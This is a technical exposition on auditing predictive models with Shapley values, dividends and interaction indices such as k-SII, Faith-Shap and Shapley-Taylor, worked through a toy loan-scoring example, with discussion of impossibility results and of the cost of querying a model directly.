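Both explanations reproduce all eight outputs exactly, and the absolute effects add up to 65 in each. Explanation A matches the formula. Explanation B seems to show that the form by itself removes 15 points, although an applicant with the form and no flag loses none. The OR term offsets the −15, but an auditor reading one line at a time could easily miss this. Audit reports should therefore state whether their numbers are dividends or fitted effects.

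### Whether the same dividends recur

In *Does a Neural Network Really Encode Symbolic Concepts?*, Li and Zhang (2023) raise a doubt about their own group's work, that dividends might be "just a mathematical transformation" without any meaning. They reason that if dividends represent something a network has learned, the same sets should have large dividends across different inputs and networks.

For inputs of the same class, they listed the sets that most often had large dividends. Lists of 30 to 100 sets usually covered more than 60 to 80 percent of an individual input's large dividends. Zhang and colleagues later reported that 100 sets covered 83.0 percent for photographs of faces with glasses and 68.7 percent for 3D models of motorbikes. With nine features there are about a thousand possible AND and OR terms, so 100 chosen at random would cover about 10 percent, well below the reported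 coverage.

Li and Zhang also compared networks trained separately for the same task. Between about 50 and 95 percent of the sets with large dividends in one network also had large dividends in the other, compared with less than 5 percent for random sets. The percentage was higher when they counted only the very largest dividends in the first network. When they gave some of the training examples random labels, the overlap between inputs fell. Sets therefore do not recur automatically, and their recurrence suggests that dividends reflect what a network has learned.

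A stricter comparison gives a less favourable result. Ren, Li and colleagues compared the sizes of all dividends in pairs of networks that differed only in their random starting values. On a scale where 1 means identical sizes, five-layer networks with ordinary training scored between 0.25 and 0.40. The measure ignores signs, so it would count a bonus in one network and an equal penalty in the other as agreement.

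The effects that single-feature scores are most likely to miss are also the least likely to recur in a separately trained network. Zhang and colleagues trained two image networks on separate halves of a dataset. More than 70 percent of the single-feature effects in one network also appeared in the other, but only about a third of the six-feature effects did.

For an auditor of one deployed model, dividends that recur across applicants are more useful than dividends that recur across models. In the loan model, the pair of postcode and form has a dividend of −30 for every applicant who has both, whatever their income, and zero for everyone else. The auditor can state a pattern like this as a rule and test it by querying the model directly.

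### An audit of legal language models

In *Evaluating the Correctness of Inference Patterns Used by LLMs for Judgment* (2024), Zhang's group used fitted AND and OR effects to check four language models on legal cases. Experts chose ten phrases from each case, and 16 legal experts and volunteers marked which phrases should matter to the judgment. The group concluded that more than half of the effects were unreasonable, even when the model's judgment was correct.

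This figure needs care because it is based on the absolute sizes of effects, so it counts them in full even when they cancel out. In one case, Andy bit Charlie, and then Bob killed Charlie with a shovel. In one model's score for judging Andy's act an assault, "death" had an effect of −1.04, "with a shovel" 0.93 and "injuring" 0.19. All three effects counted as unreliable because the phrases describe Bob's act, but they add up to only 0.08. In the paper, more than 60 percent of effects cancelled in this way.

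The paper's evidence of occupational bias is more convincing. In a robbery case where the victim was "a judge", the model's output was "Robbery". When the researchers changed the occupation to "a volunteer", the output became "Not mentioned". "A lawyer" and "a policeman" kept the original output, while "a programmer" changed it. These tests query the model directly, so they would show the problem even if nobody had computed an effect. An auditor can use the effects here to choose which phrase to change.

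### How masking values and cut-offs change the list

Ren, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Can We Faithfully Represent Absence States to Compute Shapley Values*, show how much dividends depend on the value that replaces an absent feature. Their example is the function w(x − 2)(y − 3), explained at x = 3 and y = 4. With replacement values of 2 and 3, the only dividend is w, for the pair. With replacement values of 1 and 1, there are four:

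- 2w for the empty set
- −4w for x
- −3w for y
- 6w for the pair

In general, each unsuitable replacement value can double the number of dividends that a single product produces.

The paper treats the replacement values that give the simplest explanation as the correct ones and proposes a way to learn them. Ren, Li and colleagues also adjust replacement values to get fewer large dividends, though they keep the values close to each feature's average. The short lists of large dividends therefore result partly from how the researchers set up the table.

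For an auditor, the simplest explanation can be the wrong goal. These are the refused applicant's dividends under four reference cases.

| Reference case (I, P, L) | Nonzero dividends | Total absolute size |
|---|---|---|
| (0,0,0) | I 20, P 15, {P,L} −30 | 65 |
| (0,1,0) | I 20, L −30 | 50 |
| (0,0,1) | I 20, P −15 | 35 |
| (1,1,0) | L −30 | 30 |

Only the most complicated explanation shows that the penalty depends on two features. In the others, the reference applicant already has the flag or the form, so the penalty seems to come from one feature. With all eight applicants as reference data, the pair's dividend shrinks to −7.5.

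The cut-off for a "large" dividend is another choice. Li and Zhang usually set it at 5 percent of the largest dividend for the same input, but used 10 percent when testing whether dividends recur across inputs. The largest dividend may have nothing to do with the rule in question. Suppose the lender adds 700 points for a guarantor and requires 760 points for approval. With a guarantor, the refused applicant scores 755 and is still refused because of the penalty. But the cut-off is 35 points, 5 percent of 700, so the −30 is left off the list. An auditor would do better to set the cut-off in points, at a level that could change a decision.

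### Cost and accumulated noise

Computing exact dividends requires the whole coalition table, which has 1,024 values for 10 features and 1,073,741,824 for 30. At 1,000 queries a second, filling the table for 30 features would take 12 days with a single reference case and more than three years with 100.

This is why most of the experiments use about ten features. The researchers choose some words or parts of an image as features and leave the rest of the input unchanged. A rule that involves an unchanged part can then look simpler than it is. If the auditor of the loan model keeps the form fixed at the applicant's value instead of analysing it, the penalty appears as a dividend of −15 for the postcode alone.

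Errors in the table are a further problem, because a dividend for k features adds and subtracts 2^k entries. Ren, Gao and colleagues point out that if the errors are independent, the variance of the dividend is 2^k times that of one entry. If each entry has a standard error of 1 point, the dividend therefore has a standard error of 2^(k/2) points, which is 2 points for two features and 32 points for ten.

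| Features in the set | Entries combined | Standard error of the dividend |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 2 points |
| 6 | 64 | 8 points |
| 10 | 1,024 | 32 points |

A 30-point penalty is easy to detect for a pair of features but is smaller than the noise for a set of ten. Noise also makes the list of nonzero dividends longer. In a ten-feature table, 638 of the 1,024 dividends involve at least five features, and each of those has a standard error of more than 5 points even if its true value is zero.

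The auditor can avoid much of this noise by using the same reference cases for every coalition instead of drawing new ones each time. If the model always gives the same output for the same input, adding a feature it ignores then never changes a value in the table, so every dividend that includes such a feature is exactly zero. Reusing the reference cases doesn't help when the model's output for the same input varies between runs.

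*Learning to Understand* proposed a method for computing dividends from a small part of the table, which relies on most dividends being zero. A year later, Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025) reported in *SPEX* that the method fails in practice because the calculation amplifies noise. They still expect a few joint effects to account for most of a model's output, but they now look for them with a Fourier transform, which does not amplify noise in this way.

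## Choosing among Shapley interaction indices

With 20 features, an exact list of dividends has more than a million entries. A list that stops at pairs has 210 scores, and one that stops at triples has 1,350. Shapley interaction indices are rules for producing these shorter lists, and the largest group size included is called the order. Each rule must allocate the effects of larger groups among the listed scores, and how it does so can change the size of a pair's score or even its sign.

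Scoring pairs of features as well as single features can recover much of the information that single-feature scores lose. In an example from Naudot and colleagues, the output is 1 for the coalitions {x₁} and {x₂, x₃}, and 0 for all others. All three Shapley values are zero, but a score of 1 for x₁, 1 for the pair x₂ and x₃, and −1 for each pair that contains x₁ reproduces every output. *Faith-Shap* (Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar, 2022) reports a similar case in a language model that judges film reviews. In a review containing "Never forgot", each word on its own counted against a positive verdict, but the pair scored 0.818 in favour of one.

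### Why the axioms leave a choice

The axioms behind the Shapley value extend naturally to groups. Linearity and symmetry carry over directly, a feature that changes nothing must have no joint effects, and completeness requires the scores of all groups up to the chosen order to add up to the model's output for the applicant minus the reference average. These conditions allow only one rule for single features, but Tsai and colleagues explain that they allow many once pairs are included.

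The model that subtracts 30 points when features a, b and c are all present shows why. If only single features get scores, symmetry makes the three scores equal and completeness makes each of them −10. If pairs get scores too, symmetry gives all single features one score, s, and all pairs another, p. Completeness then requires only that 3s + 3p = −30. An index could satisfy every axiom with s = −10 and p = 0, with s = 0 and p = −10, or with s = 5 and p = −15. Researchers have to add another requirement to get a unique index, and they have chosen different ones.

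### Four indices and their formulas

All four indices start from the joint change, which measures what features i and j do together when they join a coalition T:

Δ_ij(T) = v(T ∪ {i,j}) − v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T ∪ {j}) + v(T)

For a larger set S, the joint change Δ_S(T) alternates signs in the same way as the dividend formula. If T is empty, Δ_S(T) is the dividend of S. Below, s and t are the sizes of S and T, n is the number of features, k is the order, and T runs over all coalitions with no members of S.

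**Shapley interaction index.** Michel Grabisch and Marc Roubens introduced this index in 1999. It averages the joint change over all coalitions that S could join:

I(S) = Σ_T [ t! (n − t − s)! / (n − s + 1)! ] × Δ_S(T)

The Shapley interaction index also satisfies the recursive axiom, which gives a pair's score a clear meaning. The score is one feature's Shapley value when the other is always present, minus its Shapley value when the other is always absent. In the loan model, the postcode's Shapley value is −15 with the form always present and 15 with it always absent, so the pair scores −30. The index does not satisfy completeness, because its scores for single features are the ordinary Shapley values. In the loan model those already add up to the full 5 points, and including the pair brings the sum to −25.

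**k-SII.** Bordt and von Luxburg (2022), in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, corrected this double counting. They call their scores n-Shapley values, but the name k-SII avoids confusion with the number of features. Groups of the maximum size k keep their interaction index. Smaller groups get

Φ_k(S) = Φ_{k−1}(S) + B_{k−s} × Σ_K I(S ∪ K)

where K runs over all sets of k − s other features, and the process starts from the Shapley values at k = 1. The constants B are the Bernoulli numbers, which begin B₁ = −1/2, B₂ = 1/6 and B₃ = 0. At order two, a feature's score is therefore its Shapley value minus half of the scores of all pairs that contain it. The scores now add up, and at k = n they are the dividends. This index suits someone who wants to divide the whole output while keeping the interaction index for the largest groups.

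**Shapley-Taylor index.** Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2020), in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*, kept completeness and replaced the recursive axiom with one about where large effects go. An effect that needs many features must not count towards any group smaller than k. Groups smaller than k therefore get exactly their dividends, and groups of size k get

(k / n) × Σ_T Δ_S(T) / C(n − 1, t)

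where C(n − 1, t) is the number of ways to choose t items from n − 1. Adding the features in a random order gives the same result. Each joint effect too large for the list goes to the last k of its features to arrive, and the score averages over all orders. The index answers what each small group does when added to the reference case, with everything larger loaded onto the groups of size k.

**Faith-Shap.** Tsai and colleagues chose the scores F that best reproduce the coalition table. Their index minimises

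Σ_S μ(S) × [ v(S) − Σ_T F(T) ]²

where S runs over all coalitions and T over the subsets of S with at most k features. The weights μ(S) are proportional to (n − 1) / [C(n, s) × s × (n − s)], and the fit must be exact for the empty and the full coalition. With k = 1, the result is the Shapley value.

For the refused loan applicant at order two, all four indices assign −30 to the pair of postcode and form, and zero to the other pairs. Faith-Shap, Shapley-Taylor and k-SII also assign 20 to income, 15 to postcode and 0 to form, which match the lender's formula. Bordt and von Luxburg prove that these three indices are always exact once the order reaches the number of features in the largest joint effect in the table, so the choice among them matters only at lower orders.

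### When the list is too short

The 30-point penalty applies only when features a, b and c occur together, so a list of pairwise interactions has no entry for it. Each index treats those 30 points differently.

| Index at order two | Each pair | Each single feature | Share of the effect (pair, single) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction index | −15 | −10 | 1/2, 1/3 |
| k-SII | −15 | 5 | 1/2, −1/6 |
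| Faith-Shap | −15 | 5 | 1/2, −1/6 |
| Shapley-Taylor | −10 | 0 | 1/3, 0 |

An applicant with two of the three features loses nothing, so no pair has any effect in this model. Every pair score in the table comes from the joint effect of all three features. k-SII and Faith-Shap also give each feature 5 points, although no feature raises an applicant's score. These points offset the pair scores, which together subtract 45 points, so that the total matches the actual loss of 30.

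Dhamdhere and colleagues consider a model with three single effects of 1 and a joint effect of w. They expect the three pairs to share w equally, as under Shapley-Taylor, and object that correcting the interaction index can give a single feature a negative score although its effect is positive. They give that score as 1 − w/3, but their own formula gives 1 − w/6, so the score turns negative when w exceeds 6, not 3. Their objection still holds, but the equal shares are not real pair effects either. Faith-Shap fits the table better. Its scores are off by 5 points in six coalitions, while those of Shapley-Taylor are off by 10 in three, so Shapley-Taylor's total squared error is twice as large.

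k-SII and Faith-Shap no longer agree when four features interact. If a 30-point penalty applies only when four features are present together, k-SII assigns −10 to each pair and 7.5 to each feature, Faith-Shap assigns −9 and 6, and Shapley-Taylor assigns −5 and 0.

Sometimes the indices disagree about the sign of an interaction. Tsai and colleagues describe 11 people working on a task that needs at least two. Each person contributes 1 unit, and every pair loses 0.1 through friction. At order two, a pair scores −0.091 under Faith-Shap, 0 under the Shapley interaction index and 0.1 under Shapley-Taylor. The scores differ because the indices give different weights to the start of the task. Two people who begin it together have a joint change of 1.9, because neither could produce anything alone. The joint change is −1.1 if one person is already there, and −0.1 if more are. The weight on the case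 where nobody else is present is 18 percent under Shapley-Taylor, 10 percent under the Shapley interaction index and less than 5 percent under Faith-Shap. Tsai and colleagues consider −0.1 the intuitive answer, which favours their own index, Faith-Shap, but someone who wants to know what happens when two people start from nothing has reason to prefer a positive score.

The indices do worse on a rule that an auditor might really meet. Suppose a lender subtracts 30 points from the score of anyone with at least two of three warning flags. Dhamdhere and colleagues analyse the same pattern as a majority vote and find that the interaction index gives every pair zero. For an applicant with all three flags, k-SII and Faith-Shap also give every pair zero, and they give each flag −10. An auditor would conclude that each flag lowers the score by 10 points regardless of the others, but one flag alone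 has no effect. Shapley-Taylor gives each flag zero and each pair −10, which at least shows that the flags matter only in combination.

### The exclusive-or theorem

*The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues, June 2026) proves a result about a model whose output depends on three inputs at once. The model computes an exclusive-or of the inputs, which is 1 when an odd number of them are 1, and 0 otherwise. The inputs are independent and equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the reference data contain all combinations equally often.

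Randomizing even one input makes the average output 1/2, so every coalition has value 1/2 except the one with all three inputs, which has value 0 or 1. Besides the reference average, the only nonzero dividend is therefore the triple's, which is 1/2 or −1/2. By the theorem, Shapley-Taylor, Faith-Shap and high-order k-SII return zero for every pair, while the interaction index and order-two k-SII return 1/4 or −1/4.

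The statement gives the maximum order for k-SII but not for Shapley-Taylor or Faith-Shap, and the zeros depend on the maximum order. These are the pair scores from the indices' formulas.

| Index | Pair score, list stops at pairs | Pair score, list includes triples |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction index | ±1/4 | ±1/4 |
| k-SII | ±1/4 | 0 |
| Faith-Shap | ±1/4 | 0 |
| Shapley-Taylor | ±1/6 | 0 |

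In the right-hand column, Shapley-Taylor, Faith-Shap and k-SII also give the triple its full score of ±1/2. The pairs' zeros are correct, and an auditor misses the effect only by ignoring the triple. If the list stops at pairs, none of the indices returns zero.

Aghilar and colleagues say the theorem shows an exact failure on this one model and is "not a universal impossibility statement". They expect the same problem wherever a table has joint effects of three or more features and none of fewer. Whether a table has this pattern depends on the reference data as well as the model. If the single reference case is (0,0,0) and the audited input is (1,1,1), the exclusive-or has dividends of 1 for each feature, −2 for each pair and 4 for the triple. The interaction index, k-SII and Faith-Shap at order two then give every pair zero, while Shapley-Taylor gives each pair −2/3.

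The paper's experiments add little to the proof. Aghilar and colleagues trained networks on the exclusive-or and divided their own measures of joint influence by the pair scores. They report a ratio of about 411 for the interaction index. Under the theorem, its scores would be 1/4 or −1/4 and the ratio would be about 2. Positive and negative scores may have cancelled when averaged over inputs, but that would not happen in an audit of a single decision.

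One useful idea in their proposed remedy is to record a feature's smallest and largest contributions across coalitions as well as the average. For the refused applicant's postcode flag, these are −15 and 15, while the Shapley value is zero.

### Pure, partial and full effects

Functional ANOVA, an older idea from statistics, writes a model as a sum of a constant, an effect for each feature, an effect for each pair of features, and so on. In *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory*, Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues (2025) use this decomposition to classify attribution methods by how much of the larger joint effects they include.

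- A pure effect measures what a feature or group does when all other features are absent.
- A full effect measures what it does when all others are present.
- A partial effect averages over the coalitions in between.

For single features, the partial effect is the Shapley value and the full effect is the leave-one-out score. For interactions, the pure effect is the dividend, and all four indices give partial effects for groups of the maximum size. The partial interactions below come from the Shapley interaction index.

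| Effect | Pure | Partial | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Postcode alone | 15 | 0 | −15 |
| Form alone | 0 | −15 | −30 |
| Interaction of postcode and form | −30 | −30 | −30 |
| Interaction of a and b in the three-feature penalty | 0 | −15 | −30 |

The last two rows suggest a test that needs little computation. If a pair's pure and full interactions differ, at least one larger group containing the pair has a joint effect. Each interaction takes only four coalition values to compute, while an exact partial effect takes the whole table. Equal interactions don't rule out larger effects, because several of them can cancel out.

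The differences also occur in trained models. Fumagalli and colleagues measured how much each feature contributed to the variance of a boosted-tree model's predictions of California house prices. Median income had almost no pure effect but a strong full effect, mainly through interactions with latitude and longitude. In a language model's rating of the sentence "The acting was bad, but the movie enjoyable", the word "but" had a negative pure effect and positive partial and full effects.

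Their guide bases the choice of method on four questions: whether to explain one decision or the model overall; whether to score single features, groups as a whole or interactions; how to fill in absent features; and how much of the larger joint effects to include. Scoring a group as a whole differs from scoring its interaction. Postcode and form together change the refused applicant's score by −15, but their interaction is −30 because it excludes the 15 points that the flag adds on its own.

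Whether a model has interactions can depend on the scale of its output. A model that multiplies two positive factors has an interaction, but the logarithm of its output has none. *Beyond Additivity* (She, 2025) proposes a method that learns an increasing transformation of the output that makes contributions as close to additive as possible. No such transformation can remove the interaction created by the hidden rule in the loan model. The flag raises the score with one form and lowers it with the other, and an increasing transformation preserves both directions. An effect that changes sign is therefore stronger evidence of a combined rule than one that only changes size.

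### Matching the index to the audit question

To find out whether a feature changed this decision, the auditor should use the full effect. With a single reference case, this is the same as a direct query test and takes two model outputs. To test several features at once, the auditor can replace them together. An interaction index is unsuitable here because it averages over coalitions in which other features of the applicant have already been replaced.

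Faith-Shap is a reasonable first way to check whether the model uses a feature anywhere, because it fits the whole table. If the calculation is exact and the value function is interventional, a nonzero score for the feature, or for any group that contains it, proves that the feature changes at least one entry. A zero score doesn't prove that the model ignores the feature, because one applicant's table may not show the rule that uses it, so the check has to cover many applicants and more than one reference case.

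Shapley-Taylor is the best choice for finding features that matter only in combination, as long as the maximum order is larger than the groups of interest. An auditor studying pairs should include triples, because the scores for single features and pairs are then their pure effects. If the maximum order is two, a pair's score can be a share of a larger group's effect, as in the three-feature penalty.

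### Raising the order

An auditor rarely knows in advance how many features a rule combines. In a random forest that predicts income from census data, Bordt and von Luxburg found joint effects of very high order, so scoring only pairs may well not be enough. They point out that k-SII scores change with the order only if the model has larger joint effects. The auditor can therefore recalculate the scores with the order raised by one and check whether they change.

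In the loan model, going from single features to pairs changes the postcode's score from 0 to 15 and the form's from −15 to 0. Adding triples changes nothing further. For the rule about two of three warning flags, adding triples changes each pair's k-SII score from 0 to −30 and gives the triple a score of 60, which shows that the order-two result was misleading.

An auditor who raises the maximum interaction order needs to know which scores can change. The Shapley interaction index gives a group the same score at every order, so the auditor should look for nonzero scores among the newly added groups. Under Shapley-Taylor, the only existing scores that can change are those of the previously largest groups. Under k-SII, single-feature scores do not change between orders three and four, because the Bernoulli number B₃ is zero.

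Scores that stay the same when the order is raised are weaker evidence than scores that change. Suppose a lender subtracts 15 points for three of four warning flags and 30 for all four. For an applicant with all four, k-SII at order two gives each pair −5 and each flag 0. At order three, these scores stay the same and every triple scores zero, even though the rule subtracts nothing until an applicant has three flags. Faith-Shap scores don't change either. Shapley-Taylor scores do, with each pair going from −5 to 0, but other rules can leave them unchanged in the same way. The auditor should therefore also compare the scores with a few coalition values. Here the k-SII scores add up to a loss of 5 points when only two flags are present, but a single query shows no loss.

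## Whether groups and interactions escape the impossibility theorem

Bilodeau and colleagues proved that a single feature's score is not guaranteed to predict how the output responds to a change in that feature any better than random guessing. Scores for groups and interactions keep information that single-feature scores average away, but they are computed from the same coalition table. Whether the extra information helps depends on whether the table covers the change the auditor is asking about.

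### The theorem for several features at once

In an appendix, Bilodeau and colleagues extend their theorem to any set of features. Suppose the auditor asks what happens when income and loan amount both move within a distance δ of the applicant's values, and sees the scores of both features. The reference data again include values outside that range, and the owner could again have built a model that is piecewise linear there. As before, specificity is then at most 1 − sensitivity for every rule that turns the scores into a verdict.

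The proof uses models that, near the applicant, are sums of one-feature functions, such as g₁(income) + g₂(amount). An auditor can therefore fail even when the model has no interactions. The proof does not cover an auditor who asks about an interaction, because a sum of this kind has none.

No one seems to have extended Bilodeau and colleagues' impossibility theorem to Owen values, dividends or interaction indices in published work. The impossibility theorem of Caraker and colleagues concerns rankings across retrained copies, and the lower bounds of You and colleagues concern how badly single-feature scores fit the table. The argument below is derived from Bilodeau and colleagues' construction, but they do not state the result themselves.

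### Two models with the same table

Suppose a model is a sum of one-feature functions, f(x) = f₁(x₁) + … + f_n(x_n). Under the interventional value function,

v(S) = Σ f_i(x_i) over features in S + Σ E[f_i(X_i)] over the others.

This holds even if the features are correlated, because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. Adding feature i to any coalition changes the value by f_i(x_i) − E[f_i(X_i)], which is also the feature's Shapley value. The impossibility proof lets us choose the slope of each f_i outside the range, and a suitable slope makes this difference zero. If every f_i has such a slope, no feature changes the value of any coalition, and v(S) = f(x) for every coalition S.

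We can build two models this way, one that satisfies the null hypothesis and one that satisfies the alternative. Adding a constant to one makes their outputs for the applicant equal without affecting how they respond to changes in the input. Their coalition tables are then identical, with the same number in all 2^n entries.

The table is constant for both models, so every Owen value is zero whatever the partition, because Owen values average differences between entries. All dividends except the empty set's are zero too. *KernelSHAP-IQ* (2024) describes an interaction index as a weighted average of discrete derivatives, the joint changes Δ_S(T) defined earlier, which are also zero here. A new index would not help if it kept the usual axioms of linearity, symmetry and the null-player condition. *SHAP-IQ* (2023) treats all indices that satisfy these axioms as one class, and none of them assigns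 joint effects to a feature that changes no entry.

Even an auditor who computed all these scores, or read the table itself, would reject the null hypothesis with the same probability for both models. Specificity and sensitivity therefore sum to at most 1 for coalition methods too. Grouping features makes the auditor's position slightly worse, because group scores use only coalitions made of whole groups, as *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (2023) explains. The derivation does not cover the corrected scores of Létoffé and colleagues, which use a value function based on guarantees over all inputs.

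A simpler argument also covers models with interactions. Reference data are finite in practice, and *Statistical Aspects of SHAP* (2022) counts 2^n artificial inputs for each reference case, where n is the number of features. With three features and 100 reference cases, the table depends on at most 701 different inputs rather than 800, because the full coalition gives the applicant's own input every time. Two models with the same outputs on those inputs have the same table, but flexible models can still differ a short distance from them.

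### A product that leaves no trace

An interaction can disappear, for example, in the two-feature model f(a,b) = ab. Here a and b might be income and years at the current address, rescaled so that zero is the average. In the reference data, the two features are independent and symmetric around zero. The applicant is average on both, at (0,0).

| Features kept | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
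| none | E[a] × E[b] | 0 |
| a | 0 × E[b] | 0 |
| b | E[a] × 0 | 0 |
| both | 0 × 0 | 0 |

A model that outputs 0 for everyone has the same table. But moving this applicant to (0.5, 0.5) raises the first model's output by 0.25, while moving them to (0.5, −0.5) lowers it by 0.25. The methods designed to find interactions give zero for the first model, even though it consists entirely of an interaction.

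Switching to the conditional value function does not help, because it gives the same values when features are independent. The gradient is also zero at (0,0), and changing either feature alone has no effect, so the auditor has to change both.

The interaction does appear for other applicants, such as one at (0.5, 0.5), where the pair's dividend is 0.25. It would appear even at (0, 0) if a and b were correlated. For example, if their product averaged 0.3 in the reference data, the pair's dividend there would be 0.3. An exact zero is a special case, but applicants near the average have almost the same problem. At (0.1, 0.1) the dividend is 0.01, which an auditor would probably ignore, even though moving from there to (0.6, 0.6) raises the output by 0.35.

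### Yes-or-no features and a single reference case

The original loan model is different because its features are yes-or-no and its reference data consist of one case. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) uses the name Baseline Shapley for the Shapley value with a single reference case. Each entry in the Baseline Shapley table is one actual output of the model, not an average. Where the applicant and the reference case differ on a yes-or-no feature, the only possible change to the applicant's value is to replace it with the reference value.

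Dividends then give exact answers about switching features off. If R is the set of features to switch to their reference values, the output falls by

Σ d(S), over all sets S that contain at least one feature in R.

For the refused applicant, switching off income and the postcode flag together changes the score by −(20 + 15 − 30) = −5, from 55 to 50. Querying the model directly would give the same score, but the dividends also show which combination of features is responsible for the change.

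For the approved applicant (1,0,1), whose table showed no trace of the hidden rule, the auditor can choose the opposite reference case, (0,1,0). The table then contains all eight possible inputs, and the nonzero dividends are 20 for income, −15 for the postcode, −30 for the form and 30 for postcode and form together. The applicant's postcode is not flagged, while the reference case's is. The pair's +30 reveals the hidden rule that the form takes 30 points off only when the postcode is flagged.

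This works only if every feature has two values. With ten features of three values each, there are 59,049 possible inputs, and one applicant and one reference case cover at most 1,024 of them.

Coalition methods can therefore find a criterion only if it affects the output at inputs in the table. If the table averages over several reference cases, those effects must also not cancel out. These conditions matter more than the choice among groups, dividends and indices.

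### Assumptions about the model

An auditor who knows something about the model can rule out some of the alternatives that share a table, but knowing that it has no large interactions is not enough. The models in the impossibility proof are sums of one-feature functions, so they have no interactions. For such models, Bordt and von Luxburg's guarantee that three of the interaction indices are exact at a high enough order also applies to Shapley values.

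The two results are compatible because the exact score is a single number, f_i(x_i) − E[f_i(X_i)]. It measures how far feature i's curve is above or below its average at the applicant's value, but not whether the curve rises or falls there.

The useful assumptions are about the shape of the curve. If it is a straight line, the auditor can find the slope by dividing the score by the applicant's distance from the average. Even then, the method doesn't work for an applicant exactly at the average, whose score is zero whatever the slope.

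An auditor can use scores for many applicants to find the shape of a feature's effect without assuming that it is straight. Bordt and von Luxburg trained a model without interactions on US survey data about travel, then plotted one feature's scores for people in the test set. The points lay almost exactly on the curve the model had learned. If the model had contained interactions, people with the same value for the feature could have had different scores, and the points would have scattered.

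### More applicants and reference cases

With enough applicants, even single-feature scores can show whether a model uses a feature. Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025), in *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, prove this for interventional Shapley values. Their theorem requires scores at every combination of the individual feature values found in the data, including combinations that no real person has. A feature's score is zero at all of these points if and only if the model's output does not depend on that feature at any of them.

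An auditor who computes the scores only for real people's records can miss a feature that the model uses. The paper constructs a model with two features for data that lie on a ring. The first feature's score is zero everywhere on the ring, even though the output there depends on it. This happens because the scores also use the model's outputs off the ring, which the researchers chose so that the effects cancel. A model's owner could hide a feature's influence in the same way. The remedy is to shuffle each column of the data separately, so that the records combine values from different people, and to compute the scores for those records.

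Scores that are small but not zero give a much weaker guarantee. Suppose a model has d features and outputs between 0 and 1, and a feature's average absolute score over the shuffled distribution is at most ε. Then some model that ignores the feature has a mean squared difference of less than d²ε from the original. A model that always outputs 0.5 has a mean squared difference of at most 0.25, so the guarantee is informative only if d²ε is below 0.25. That requires ε to be below 0.0025 for ten features, and below about 0.0000025 for the 315 inputs of the Rotterdam welfare model.

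Using several reference cases also helps, especially if the auditor keeps the results for each case separate. Luke Merrick and Ankur Taly's *The Explanation Game* (2019), not to be confused with the 2025 work on guarantees, shows that scores based on many reference cases are averages of the scores based on each one. For f = ab and the applicant at (0,0), the pair's dividend is 1 with the reference case (1,1) and −1 with (1,−1). The average is zero, but either result alone reveals the interaction. Keeping the results separate takes no more queries than averaging them.

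The separate outputs can also help with questions about small changes. If some reference cases have incomes close to the applicant's, their outputs show how the model behaves nearby. The impossibility proof works by making the outputs for distant cases offset these nearby outputs in the average.

Another way to add inputs is to include values between the reference case and the applicant. *Aumann-SHAP* (2026) divides each feature's change into small steps and treats every step as a separate player. This would distinguish the two income models that had the same score of 5. With steps of 5 from the reference income of 20 to the applicant's 50, the inputs include an income of 45, where model A gives 50 points and model B gives 60. But the steps stop at the applicant's income, so they would miss a difference that begins above 50. The number of inputs also grows quickly. With ten features and six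 steps each, the full grid has 7¹⁰ inputs, or about 282 million.

### Direct queries and their cost

The most reliable way around the theorem is to query the model at the inputs the question is about. Bilodeau and colleagues prove how many random queries are enough. Suppose the auditor wants to know whether the output stays constant when k features move by up to δ, or rises by at least ε somewhere in that range. The auditor queries the model at random inputs within the range and rejects the hypothesis that the output is constant if any output differs from the applicant's.

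This never gives a false alarm, so specificity is 1. Sensitivity depends on how steep the model can be. Let L be the most the output can change when no feature moves by more than one unit. A rise of ε then takes a distance of at least ε/L to disappear, so all inputs closer than that to the peak also show a change. They make up a share (ε/(Lδ))^k of the range, and with q queries

sensitivity ≥ 1 − [1 − (ε/(Lδ))^k]^q.

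The paper's example has ten features and about 20,000 evaluations. If ε/(Lδ) is 0.4, about one random query in 9,500 falls close enough to the peak. The auditor then has about an 88 percent chance of detecting the change with 20,000 queries, and a 90 percent chance with 22,000. The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features that move together.

| Features moved together | Queries for 90 percent sensitivity |
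|---|---|
| 1 | 5 |
| 2 | 14 |
| 3 | 35 |
| 5 | 224 |
| 10 | about 22,000 |
| 20 | about 209 million |

The calculation assumes that the peak is not near the edge of the range. If the peak is in a corner, where all ten features are at their limits, much less of the surrounding area lies inside the range, and reaching the same sensitivity can take 22 million queries. Even if the auditor chooses inputs systematically instead of at random, the number of queries needed still grows exponentially with the number of features. With these numbers, the range for ten features has room for 1,024 separate peaks, so an auditor with fewer queries than that can always miss one.

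An auditor must also know L. The outputs of models built from decision trees jump suddenly, so no finite L exists for them and the formula gives no guarantee. Random queries, however many, could miss a rule that applies only within a very narrow band of incomes.

The number of queries is manageable if the auditor changes only a few features at a time. With 20 features there are 190 pairs, and checking them all at 14 queries each takes 2,660 queries. Checking all 1,140 triples takes 39,900. Both are far below the 1,048,576 entries of the full coalition table. To separate a joint effect of two features from their individual effects, the auditor needs two more queries for each input, changing one feature at a time. This search keeps all other features at the applicant's values, so it covers only criteria that can affect that applicant through the features changed.

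## Estimating interactions in models with many inputs

With 20 features, an auditor can check every pair and triple by direct query. The 315 inputs of the Rotterdam welfare model form more than 5 million triples and about 25 billion sets of five, so nobody can query them all, let alone fill the coalition table. If the model consists of decision trees and the auditor has access to them, the auditor can still compute exact interaction scores from their structure. Otherwise the auditor has to query a few thousand coalitions and estimate the rest. The estimates are often accurate on average, but they can miss a rule that few coalitions trigger.

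### Exact scores for tree models

Many models for tabular data add up the outputs of hundreds of decision trees. A tree sends each applicant down a path of yes-or-no splits to a leaf, which holds the tree's output. Whether an applicant reaches a leaf depends only on the features along the path to it, so features that never share a path have no joint effect. *Beyond TreeSHAP* (Muschalik, Fumagalli and colleagues, 2024) introduces TreeSHAP-IQ, an algorithm that uses this fact to compute Shapley interaction scores of any order in one pass through each tree.

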